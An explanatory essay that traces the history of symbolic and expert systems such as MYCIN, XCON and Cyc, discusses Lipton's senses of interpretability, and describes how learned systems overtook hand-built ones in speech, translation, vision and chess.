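# Neurosymbolic AI and deep learning: why interpretable symbolic systems have not reached state-of-the-art performance

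## Symbolic, neural and neurosymbolic systems, and what interpretable means

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit symbols, facts and rules, and reasons by manipulating them. A person can read the contents of such a system line by line. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units, by adjusting the numbers that connect the units until the network makes few errors on a body of data. Deep learning now performs best on most tasks, but large networks have billions or even trillions of these numbers, and nobody can tell what they mean by reading them. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbolic representation or reasoning, usually in the hope of getting both the accuracy of a network and the readability of explicit rules.

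### One leaf, three systems

Consider a photograph of a single leaf and the task of naming its species. Botanists have long done this with written identification keys, which make extensive use of leaf characters such as shape, as *A Novel Method of Automatic Plant Species Identification* notes. A symbolic program can store a small key as a list of rules:

1. If the margin has deep lobes, answer oak.
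2. If the margin has teeth, the shape is oval and the surface is rough, answer elm.
3. If the margin has teeth, the shape is oval and the surface is smooth, answer wild cherry.
4. Otherwise, answer "unknown".

A person wrote every line, and a botanist who disagrees with one can change it. But a photograph consists of pixels, and none of them is labelled "toothed", so somebody first has to write code that measures the leaf. For example, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *One-hundred plant species leaves data set* (2012) covers sixteen leaves from each of a hundred species and describes each leaf by 64 numbers for the margin, 64 for the shape and 64 for the texture.

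Wäldchen, Rzanny and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Automated plant species identification* that turning images into measurements takes about 90% of the development time. One system in their review measured twelve features of leaf shape and identified 90% of leaves correctly across 32 species, but it only worked for species whose leaves differ largely in shape. Another measured the teeth along the leaf margin and was about 76% accurate on eight species, but it did not work for leaves without pronounced teeth. Both systems were at most half symbolic, because people chose the features but a statistical classifier, rather than a list of rules, used data to determine how much each one counted.

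A network trained end to end learns the whole mapping from pixels to a probability for each species, without a hand-written measuring step.

Training works on the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences the next. They start out random. Suppose the network processes a photograph of an elm leaf and gives elm a probability of 0.2. The loss is a single number that measures the error. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which here is about 1.61 and would be 0 for a perfect prediction. Calculus supplies the gradient: for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

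w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The procedure runs over many photographs, many times. It depends on a loss that responds smoothly to small changes. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, says in Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI* that the method "basically requires all the modules in the system to be differentiable". An if-then rule jumps from false to true with no slope in between, which is why training a network together with rules takes extra machinery.

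The neurosymbolic version of the leaf system splits the work. A network looks after the pixels and outputs a probability for each named feature, and the rules do the rest. Say the network gives 0.9 for toothed, 0.8 for oval and 0.7 for rough. (A symbol whose probability of being true comes from a network is a neural predicate.) If the three features are independent, the elm rule holds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, and the wild cherry rule with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, give a general form of this calculation. For yes/no features it comes down to a sum:

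F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(ω)

Here φ is the formula, and ω ranges over the eight ways of assigning true or false to the features. The term l(φ, ω) is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, and b(ω) is the probability the network gives the assignment. Two assignments satisfy the formula "elm or wild cherry", and the sum is 0.72. Computing this sum is called weighted model counting. Unlike the end-to-end network, this system lets a botanist who can see that the leaf is smooth set "rough" to zero by hand, which changes the answer from elm to wild cherry.

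### A short chronology

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw presented the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems by manipulating logical formulas. John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence" for a workshop at Dartmouth College that summer, argued for programs that would use mathematical logic to reason about everyday matters, as Belle and Marcus recount in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026). Neural networks are at least as old, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described artificial neurons in the 1940s.

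Symbolic AI became commercial in the 1970s and 1980s through expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984, aimed to encode common sense in the same way. Interest in neural networks revived in the mid-1980s, after researchers showed that backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the gradient, could train several layers at once. Neither approach met expectations, and interest and funding declined for years.

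The turn to deep learning came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Enormous datasets and fast graphics processors had made it practical to train such networks. Later in the decade, laboratories began to build foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data and then used for many tasks. Plant recognition also adopted these models. PlantCLEF, an annual plant-identification contest, started in 2011 with 71 species. According to *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026), every team that wrote up its entry in 2024 or 2025 used DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on 142 million images.

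Attempts to join networks and logic go back decades too, but papers on neurosymbolic AI only multiplied from around 2021, by a count that appears in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*

### What counts as neurosymbolic

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic systems into six types in a lecture published in 2022. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents the types as a scale of increasingly close integration.

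| Type | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary neural network with symbols, such as words, as input and output | A machine-translation network |
| 2 | A symbolic problem solver that calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo, which searches a tree of Go moves and uses networks to pick promising ones |
| 3 | A network that turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic program that reasons over them | NS-VQA, which answers questions about pictures |
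| 4 | A network that learns from examples generated by symbolic rules | Guillaume Lample and François Charton's network for solving integrals |
| 5 | A network with logical rules built into its loss or weights | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | A network with full symbolic reasoning inside it | None existed, in Kautz's judgment |

The leaf system with named features sits beside NS-VQA in Type 3.

Kautz's scheme is so broad that even a plain translation network counts as neurosymbolic, so under it, it makes little sense to ask why neurosymbolic systems trail deep learning. De Smet and De Raedt therefore follow an older, stricter usage from Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb, in which the term covers research that integrates neural learning with symbolic knowledge representation and logical reasoning in a principled way. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*,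 similarly require an actual symbolic component, such as a solver, a set of logical rules or a state-action schema, and complain that authors often apply the label to methods that have none. Their keyword search of leading conferences found 172 papers, from which they excluded short papers, those with uninterpretable methods and those that used logic alone.

Researchers disagree about what counts as neurosymbolic AI. In *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar of 34 researchers and list open disputes, including whether the learning component must be a neural network, how tightly the parts must connect and whether large language models qualify on their own. Kautz's own usage has shifted toward tool use. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, which lists Kautz's papers, describes the subject as enabling language models to use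 formal reasoning tools. Researchers dispute whether a model that only calls outside software counts as neurosymbolic.

### The senses of "interpretable"

People commonly describe symbolic systems as interpretable and neural networks as black boxes. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" covers several distinct properties, and that a claim about it means little until its author defines the term.

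The most demanding property is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. A person can do this with the four leaf rules but not with a network of a hundred million weights.

Decomposability means that every input, parameter and step of the model has an intuitive meaning. A rule about toothed margins qualifies, but a rule about the 37th of the 64 margin numbers does not, because that number has no intuitive meaning. Lipton adds that intuitive meanings can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

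Tracing one decision means following the steps behind a single answer. Lipton treats this as a variety of simulatability, suited to models such as decision trees, where one answer uses only a small part of the whole. In a big model, tracing one decision can be much easier than understanding the whole model. The 2022 PlantCLEF contest covered 80,000 species, according to *Overview of PlantCLEF 2022* (2025). A tree of yes/no questions with an endpoint for each species has at least 79,999 branching points, far too many for anybody to hold in mind. Yet a well-balanced tree of that size reaches any species in at most 17 questions, which a botanist could check quickly.

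Post-hoc explanation uses separate tools to explain a trained model without changing it, so the model keeps all of its accuracy. For an image network, the explanation is often a saliency map, which marks the pixels that would most affect the output if changed. A post-hoc explanation can be plausible but misdescribe the model's computation, and Lipton notes that changing a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map.

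The remaining entry on Lipton's list is algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Later authors have used the term more loosely. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical path from input to output can be inspected, a different property that is closer to tracing.

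A symbolic format does not guarantee any of the properties that concern the finished model. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, regard neurosymbolic models as typically interpretable by design when the symbolic reasoning has bounded complexity and the symbols have the same meaning in the network as they do for its users. Even then, the trace covers only the symbolic part. In the leaf system, it would show that the answer "elm" came from toothed, oval and rough, but not why the pixels yielded 0.7 for rough.

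### Flexibility and the state of the art

Flexibility is the range of functions that a model can fit, where a function here assigns a species to every possible leaf. Three yes/no features sort all leaves into eight groups, and no list of rules over those features can separate two species that fall into the same group. A hundred species need at least seven features, and in practice many more, since leaves vary within a species and even on one plant. A network that works on pixels can fit far more complicated boundaries between species, but it needs more data to learn a good one and may fit incidental details of the training photographs. Rule lists can also be flexible with enough features and lines, but a person can no longer simulate a list that long.

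A system is state of the art when it has the best known result on a task at a given date. Researchers usually establish this with a benchmark, a fixed collection of examples with known answers. The system trains on some of the examples and is tested on others. Accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right. On Leafsnap, a collection of leaf images from 184 tree species, Wäldchen and colleagues list accuracies of 73.0% for features designed for leaves, 72.6% for general-purpose image descriptors and 97.6% for deep learning. On Flavia, which has 32 species, the figures are 90.3%, 95.9% and 99.7%.

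The gap depends on the test, however. Deep learning reached 99.8% accuracy on scanned leaves from 15 Swedish tree species, but *Fine-grained recognition of plants from images* (Šulc and Matas, 2017) cites a hand-designed texture descriptor that reached 99.38%. Published scores can also be poor evidence. Delvecchio and colleagues found that papers reported substantially inconsistent results for the same black-box models on the same benchmark. They also criticize a trend among neurosymbolic researchers of tailoring toy tasks to their own new methods.

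These scores do not measure interpretability. The usual metrics need only the predictions and the correct answers, as Lipton points out, so a four-line rule list and an unreadable network get the same score if they give the same answers. Why have symbolic and neurosymbolic systems that people can read so rarely held the top score since deep learning became dominant? How far does that pattern extend, given that readable models match black boxes on some tasks and several leading systems rely on symbolic tools?

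## Writing knowledge by hand: expert systems and Cyc

The direct way to fill a symbolic system with knowledge is to ask experts and write down what they say. Expert systems grew out of this idea. Each had a knowledge base of rules and an inference engine, a general-purpose program that applied the rules to a case. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) call this the middle road, in which experts articulate their knowledge, engineers store it explicitly, and the program mostly follows canned problem-solving tactics. Programs that reasoned from first principles also existed, but they were usually too slow for large real-world problems.

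### Rules, questions and "why"

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics. A rule in its style reads, in English:

*If the organism is gram-positive (it holds a standard laboratory dye), and it is round, and it grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.*

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, an expert's estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, where 1 means certainty. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.4, the combined factor rises from 0.7 by 40% of the distance to 1, giving 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82.

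MYCIN's inference engine worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules for inferring its identity and checked their conditions. If other rules could establish a condition, it tried those. Otherwise, it prompted the physician for an answer. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, opens with instructions for typing these answers.

Suppose the program has recorded that the organism is gram-positive and round, and now prompts the physician to enter whether it grows in chains. The physician can type "why". The program then prints the rule it is trying to apply, showing that two conditions are already established and that a third would point to streptococcus. Typing "why" again brings up the goal for which the program needed the organism's identity. The program generates these explanations from its current place in the chain of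 rules, so they are faithful to the computation, which a post-hoc explanation of a neural network may not be. However, they don't explain the reasons behind a rule, and only the expert could have told the physician why chains should count for 0.7.

### Interview, error, repair

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University documented in detail how such rules were developed. His program R1, later renamed XCON, configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers pick from hundreds of components, so most orders were one of a kind. Somebody had to check that the parts would work together, add any that were missing and lay out the 90 or so components of a typical machine. Digital had tried several times to automate the job with ordinary programs and failed.

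McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how the work began with several days at the company and two configuration manuals. These were enough for about 250 rules, which took three person-months and could handle simple orders by April 1979. One published rule has eight conditions, including the current subtask, the type of module and the number of free slots, and its only action is to start a check for panel space.

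After that, R1 repeatedly configured orders and experts inspected the results. When an expert found a fault, McDermott and the expert discussed it until they could describe the situation in which R1 had gone wrong and what it should have done. McDermott then wrote a rule for the fault, and usually several more for related matters the expert had thought of as they talked. By September the number of rules had tripled to about 750. This surprised McDermott, because special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

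### How well the systems worked

Hand-written rules could match specialists in a narrow field. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis in which the physician had to choose drugs before the laboratory identified the cause. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected the cases. Five infectious-disease faculty members at Stanford, a fellow, a resident and a medical student wrote prescriptions from the same case summaries that MYCIN received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated 100 prescriptions, including MYCIN's and the treatments the patients had actually been given, without knowing that a program had produced some of them.

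| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better | Cases accepted by most evaluators | Cases where a treatable pathogen went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

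MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 and the best faculty member received 50, so the result supports little more than parity with specialists. In each of the three cases that MYCIN lost, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while at least half of the evaluators preferred two drugs. People had also examined the patients and written the summaries. Yu and colleagues left acceptance, cost and legal liability for later, and MYCIN never entered routine clinical use.

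In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix and most at a level of detail that human configurers did not work out at all. Digital put the program into daily use in January 1980. The test had covered only a tiny sample of the possible orders, and the first year went worse than it had suggested. Between May and December, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott traces these in roughly equal parts to wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, faulty input and misunderstandings by the person reporting. On that breakdown, wrong or missing rules affected about one order in six, while people at Digital had expected at least 90% of orders to come out right.

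XCON improved with use. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page, reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with an accuracy of 95–98% and estimated savings of $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the same savings figure and says that XCON configured almost every Digital computer, but it also describes XCON as the only expert system in commercial use for several years. Success on this scale was uncommon. As late as 1987, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, described their own program as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to go into operation.

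### What experts cannot say

The first obstacle to wider success was the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts cannot state much of what they know, so an engineer cannot simply ask for it. For two of R1's subtasks, the experts swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. They were wrong, and he later replaced the procedures with about 25 rules. According to McDermott, experts could supply the missing knowledge only after they saw a mistake caused by its absence.

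This makes collecting knowledge slow, however fast people type, because somebody has to run cases until an error turns up and an expert has to notice it. In the 1979 test, the reviewers spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the other 48.

Experts could also leave out part of the task itself. McDermott had designed R1 to add missing components to incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of the total. In July 1980 a plant manager complained about this feature. The factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so a diagram of the completed machine was no use there. Fixing this took a second pass, which left out the parts with missing prerequisites and required about 50 more rules.

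Expert systems needed specialists to maintain them. Polit, a Digital employee, judges in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably their largest cost. Digital's engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over XCON. The company later trained maintainers through a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

### How exceptions multiply

Under the earlier leaf rules, a toothed, oval and rough leaf is elm. A user brings in a hazel leaf, which is toothed, roughly oval and rough with hairs, and the program identifies it as elm. The engineer then adds a rule above the old one that identifies any leaf with a toothed margin and a hairy surface as hazel. The program now identifies hazel leaves correctly, but it misidentifies wych elm leaves, which it used to get right, because they are hairy too.

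Elm leaves usually have a lopsided base, so the engineer adds "and the base is even" to the hazel rule. The program now classifies wych elm correctly. But when given a hazel leaf with a caterpillar bite on one side of the base, it answers "elm" again. To fix this, the engineer has to add a condition about damage and work out how the program can recognise it.

Each of these rules is readable and sensible by itself. The faults come from how the rules combine, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 19 million for 6,200 rules. Engineers could limit these conflicts. R1 divided its rules among subtasks, so most pairs never competed. Its inference engine also chose the more specific of two applicable rules, the one that matched all of the other's facts and some more. That settles a clash between a general rule and its exception.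 It would not settle a clash between the hazel and elm rules, because the hazel rule tests hairs and the base while the elm rule tests shape and roughness, and neither set of facts contains the other.

McDermott reports that large new capabilities were added to R1 with virtually no change to the existing rules, which is evidence that the system did not simply collapse as it grew. But he also found that adding knowledge piece by piece left the rule base convoluted and harder for people to follow. When his group rewrote the program in 1980, about 500 rules did more than 750 had done before, partly because a newer rule language made some of them unnecessary. The program then grew again, to about 850 rules by the end of that year and 2,500 by the time of Polit's article. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after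 seven years, that about half of them changed every year, and that changes were becoming steadily more difficult. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, to make the program easier to maintain. Some of the turnover came from the company's new products, which any configurator would have had to keep up with, rather than from faulty rules.

### Outside the rules

The other failure is brittleness, which means that the system does not behave sensibly in cases its rules do not cover. If someone cut an oval out of sandpaper with pinking shears and described it to the leaf program as toothed, oval and rough, the program would identify it as elm. Unlike a person, the program needs a rule that the object must be a leaf, and it has none.

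Developers can prepare an expert system for the gaps in its knowledge that they anticipate. When a user asked MYCIN how to treat pneumococcal pneumonia, it printed the three kinds of infection it covered and a notice that its knowledge base was incomplete. Brittleness comes from the gaps that nobody anticipated, where a program with only canned tactics has no deeper principles to fall back on.

Doug Lenat, a computer scientist then known for two programs that made discoveries by themselves, thought the whole field had this problem. He told WIRED (*CYC-O*, 1994) that in about 1983 he had noticed almost every branch of artificial intelligence hitting "the same brick wall". He blamed a lack of common sense, and his remedy was to write common sense down.

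### From AM to Cyc

Lenat's programs had also led him there, as Yuxi Liu recounts in *Cyc* (2025), an essay based on archival research. His 1976 doctoral project, the Automated Mathematician (AM), started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding something worth trying. One heuristic was to try a more general version of any concept that had very few examples. AM kept a list of scored tasks, always carried out the one with the highest score, and added any resulting concepts and tasks. It arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, though Lenat, who was watching, recognised and named the concepts.

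Then AM ran dry. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and that each heuristic played a part in about 24 discoveries. With H heuristics and D discoveries, counting the links between them from either side gives

24 × D = 24 × H,

so D is about equal to H. A program that cannot find new heuristics will therefore stop after roughly as many discoveries as it has heuristics. The estimate is hard to check, since Lenat never published AM's code. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna objected in 1984 that the thesis described the program too vaguely for anybody to reproduce it.

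EURISKO, the successor, could also search for new heuristics. It designed fleets that won a science-fiction war game tournament twice in a row, but it too stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that a program needs a very broad stock of ordinary knowledge before it can keep learning.

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc to build a stock of everyday knowledge. The plan was for staff to enter facts and rules in formal logic, down to the number of legs on a cat, until Cyc knew enough to understand written text. It would then learn by reading and running its own experiments, which would replace manual entry.

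By Liu's figures, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. That is less than $7 per assertion and, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, about eight minutes of labour. Each assertion was cheap, but Lenat could not establish how many would be enough. He repeatedly predicted that a breakthrough was near, but it never came. Liu dates the completion of Cyc's initial stock of knowledge to 2016 and finds no sign, nine years later, that Cyc was on its way to general intelligence.

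Cyc found some customers. WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) lists Goldman Sachs, which used it to monitor its computer infrastructure, and the Cleveland Clinic, which tried it in medical research. A document leaked by Edward Snowden suggests that the National Security Agency used it to look for terrorist threats in communications data. Liu argues that all the known commercial uses rely on standard data integration and information retrieval methods that firms like Oracle and IBM also sell, and that there is no evidence that common sense gave Cyc an advantage.

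According to Liu, Cyc also never produced results on public benchmarks. Without public scores, it could not hold the best known result on any task, and outsiders could not find out which parts of it worked. The missing scores do not prove that Cyc would have performed badly, and Cycorp, the company behind it, was financially stable for years.

### The case for Cyc

Shortly before his death in 2023, Lenat defended Cyc in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), written with the psychologist Gary Marcus. They base their case more on trust than on benchmark scores. Cyc can show every step of an argument, however long, and document the source of each piece of knowledge, so a person can audit the conclusion. Language models of the time could not do this; when a physician asked ChatGPT for its source, it cited a journal article that did not exist.

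They also argue that common sense needs a richer logic than most symbolic systems offer. Compare "every Swede has a king" with "every Swede has a mother". The grammar is the same but the meaning is not, and logic shows the difference in the order of two symbols, ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". With y ranging over Swedes:

∃x ∀y King(x, y): there is one person who is king of them all.

∀y ∃x Mother(x, y): each has a mother, and the mothers may differ.

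A knowledge graph, which stores simple facts such as "Stockholm is in Sweden", trades this kind of expressiveness for speed. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc keeps the expressiveness and still answers in real time, using techniques that help it avoid the slowest forms of inference.

They also have an answer to the problem of exceptions. Almost everything in Cyc is true only by default. Even the rule that every person has a mother older than they are must have an exception, they point out, or there would already have been infinitely many people. A trustworthy system should therefore collect arguments for and against a conclusion, weigh them, and withdraw the conclusion when better information arrives. Rules can also be limited to a context, so that standing up to cheer is fine at a football game but wrong in a lecture. This improves on the leaf program, in which one rule just overrides another.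 It does not reduce the amount of writing, though, because somebody still has to supply the exceptions, the contexts and the grounds for preferring one argument to another.

Some researchers outside the company did build on Cyc, including Kenneth Forbus's group at Northwestern University, which used Cyc's published concept hierarchy as a foundation for an open knowledge base. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it.

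### Rules from language models

Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine Cyc with language models. One way to do this is to have a language model draft the rules, which addresses the bottleneck of writing them by hand. It can draft an if-then rule on almost any subject in seconds. Would Cyc have worked if its rules had taken almost no effort to write?

The history of R1 suggests that drafting the rules was the easy part of building it. McDermott had the first 250 after three person-months, mostly from manuals and conversations. A language model could now do this much faster, and could also propose many of the exceptions that an expert forgets to mention, since other people have often written about them. The rest of the work was finding which rules were wrong or missing, which required test orders and people who could judge the results.

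Small error rates matter more in a rule base than in a list of facts, because inference chains rules together. If 99% of the drafted rules were correct, a knowledge base the size of Cyc would still contain 300,000 false ones. If errors are independent, the probability that all the rules behind a 20-rule conclusion are correct is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The audit trail helps a person find the bad rule, but only once somebody suspects the conclusion.

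Software can do much of the checking when there is a collection of solved cases. It can run the drafted rules on thousands of these cases, return the failures to the language model and ask for repairs, which is McDermott's loop without the expert. However, a neural network can be trained on the same cases, so the rules then have to compete with that network. In areas like MYCIN's, where eight specialists could not agree on the right prescription, there may be no such collection, and people have to do the checking again.

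The language model that drafts the rules can also answer questions directly, so anyone who only wants an answer can skip the knowledge base. Writing the rules down first is worth the trouble for users who need to inspect them, correct them or get the same result every time.

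## Where learned systems replaced hand-built ones

Most expert systems had no learned counterpart in their day, so nobody could compare the two approaches directly. That comparison is possible in speech recognition, translation, image recognition and board games, where hand-built systems led for years before learned systems overtook them on the same tests.

### Speech recognition

Early speech recognisers relied on phonetics. The vowel in "see", for example, has two strong resonances. A programmer could turn their frequencies into a rule, but the frequencies vary with the speaker. In 1952, Gordon Peterson and Harold Barney measured averages of about 270 and 2,290 hertz for men, 310 and 2,790 for women, and 370 and 3,200 for children. Accents, neighbouring sounds and background noise also shift them.

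The most successful system of this kind was Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 1976. It contained written pronunciations for 1,011 words, rules for how sounds change where words meet, and a small grammar of permitted sentences. A program compiled these into a single graph of about 15,000 states, and Harpy searched it for the path that best fitted the sound. It correctly interpreted about 95% of test sentences when speakers kept to the grammar.

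Hidden Markov models kept the graph and the search but took their numbers from recordings. Such a model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, each a piece of a sound. It has a probability for each step from one state to the next and for the acoustic measurements each state produces. For a recording A, the recogniser looks for the word sequence W that maximises

P(A | W) · P(W).

The first factor measures how well the words account for the sound, and the second measures how likely someone is to say them. "Two tickets" and "too tickets" sound the same, so only the second factor can distinguish them. Engineers estimated it by counting word sequences in text. By the late 1980s these models dominated the field, though linguists still wrote the dictionary that listed the sounds in each word.

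Deep networks at first replaced only one component of speech recognizers. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft kept the hidden Markov model and used a network only to score how well each state matched the sound. The word error rate on recorded telephone conversations fell from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same 309 hours of training speech. By 2016 Microsoft's error rate on a standard set of such conversations was just under 6%, about the same as that of professional transcribers.

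Later systems dropped the hidden states and the dictionary too. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, learned to transcribe speech from 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts. It still uses a fixed formula to convert audio into a spectrogram, which shows the energy at each frequency over time, and it can still search among several candidate transcripts. As of 2026, networks of this kind lead speech recognition, and some chat models take in audio without a separate recogniser.

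### Translation

Rule-based translation systems parsed a sentence with a hand-written grammar, looked up its words in a bilingual dictionary and applied further rules to produce the translation. Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated a system in 1954 that used six grammar rules and 250 words. Commercial systems such as SYSTRAN had far more of both. The approach worked well on narrow material such as Canadian weather bulletins, which the rule-based system METEO translated from 1977 to 2001.

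Unrestricted text was much harder to translate. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen," said of a boy's toy box. A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translation program would need a universal encyclopedia, and he thought it hopeless to try to supply one. Lenat's Cyc was a later attempt to write something very similar.

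In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM built a translation program that used no grammar, applying the formula their colleagues had developed for speech recognition. To translate a French sentence f, the program searched for the English sentence e that maximised P(f | e) · P(e). It estimated both factors from text, including the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

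By the early 2000s, the standard unit of statistical machine translation was the phrase. If the German "es gibt" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of translated text and lines up with "there is" 600 times and with "there are" 300 times, the phrase table stores probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. A search program splits a sentence into phrases from the table, tries their translations in different orders and keeps the combinations with the best scores. A phrase table is readable in that an engineer can trace a bad translation to an entry and delete it, though a table may have many millions of entries. Google switched from SYSTRAN to its own statistical system in 2006 and 2007.

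Neural translation replaced the table with a single network that reads the source sentence and produces the translation word by word. In 2014 a neural system built by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google scored 34.8 BLEU on an English-to-French test, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Two years later Google began using a neural system in its translation service. Bilingual raters found about 60% fewer errors on average in its translations than in those of the phrase-based system, although the test consisted of isolated, simple sentences.

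Neural translation systems no longer use a grammar, dictionary or phrase table, but they still learn from translations that people wrote, and commercial services let customers impose a glossary of fixed terms. General-purpose language models now perform best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not built specifically for translation, was among the winners for nine of the eleven language pairs in the main 2024 research contest. Models of this type can handle Bar-Hillel's sentence without a hand-written encyclopedia, and in 2026 they are the usual choice for difficult text.

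### Image recognition

Before 2012, the best image classifiers combined hand-designed features with learned weights, as the older leaf classifiers did. David Lowe introduced one widely used feature, SIFT, in 1999. SIFT divides a small patch of the image into a 4 × 4 grid and records, for each cell, how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, which change little when the light changes or the object turns.

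In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could give five answers per photograph, and it made an error if none was right. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the best entry with hand-designed features had an error rate of 26.2%, so that approach had stopped improving on this test. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%.

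AlexNet had eight layers of learned weights, about 60 million weights in all, and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games. Its 15.3% error rate slightly overstates its lead over the runner-up, because it came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of photographs. A single network trained only on the contest data had an error rate of about 18%, still far below the runner-up's.

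Many units in AlexNet's first layer responded to edges at particular angles, much as the hand-designed features did. Learning added the later steps, from edges to textures and parts, and from parts to a breed of dog. Nobody had managed to write those steps down by hand, as people had done for edges.

People still supplied some of the structure. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so its designers built in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The 1,000 categories in the ImageNet contest came from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that lexicographers at Princeton compiled by hand. By 2015 the contest's best error rate was 3.57%. In 2026 large pretrained networks lead image recognition, and ImageNet scores no longer distinguish the best of them.

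### Board games

In chess and Go, the input is exact and a few pages of rules define every legal move, so a program could in principle follow every line of play to the end. There are roughly *b*^*d* such lines, where *b* is the number of legal moves in a typical position and *d* is the length of a game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives *b* as about 35 and *d* as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go, which works out at around 10^123 and 10^360 lines. A program therefore has to stop early and judge unfinished positions.

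IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions using knowledge that people had written down. In slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processors, its designers said they aimed to put every evaluation term from chess books on the chip, along with terms for the known weaknesses of computers. The finished evaluation recognised about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on an open file, and added up their values. The machine had 480 of these chips and examined 200 million positions a second on average.

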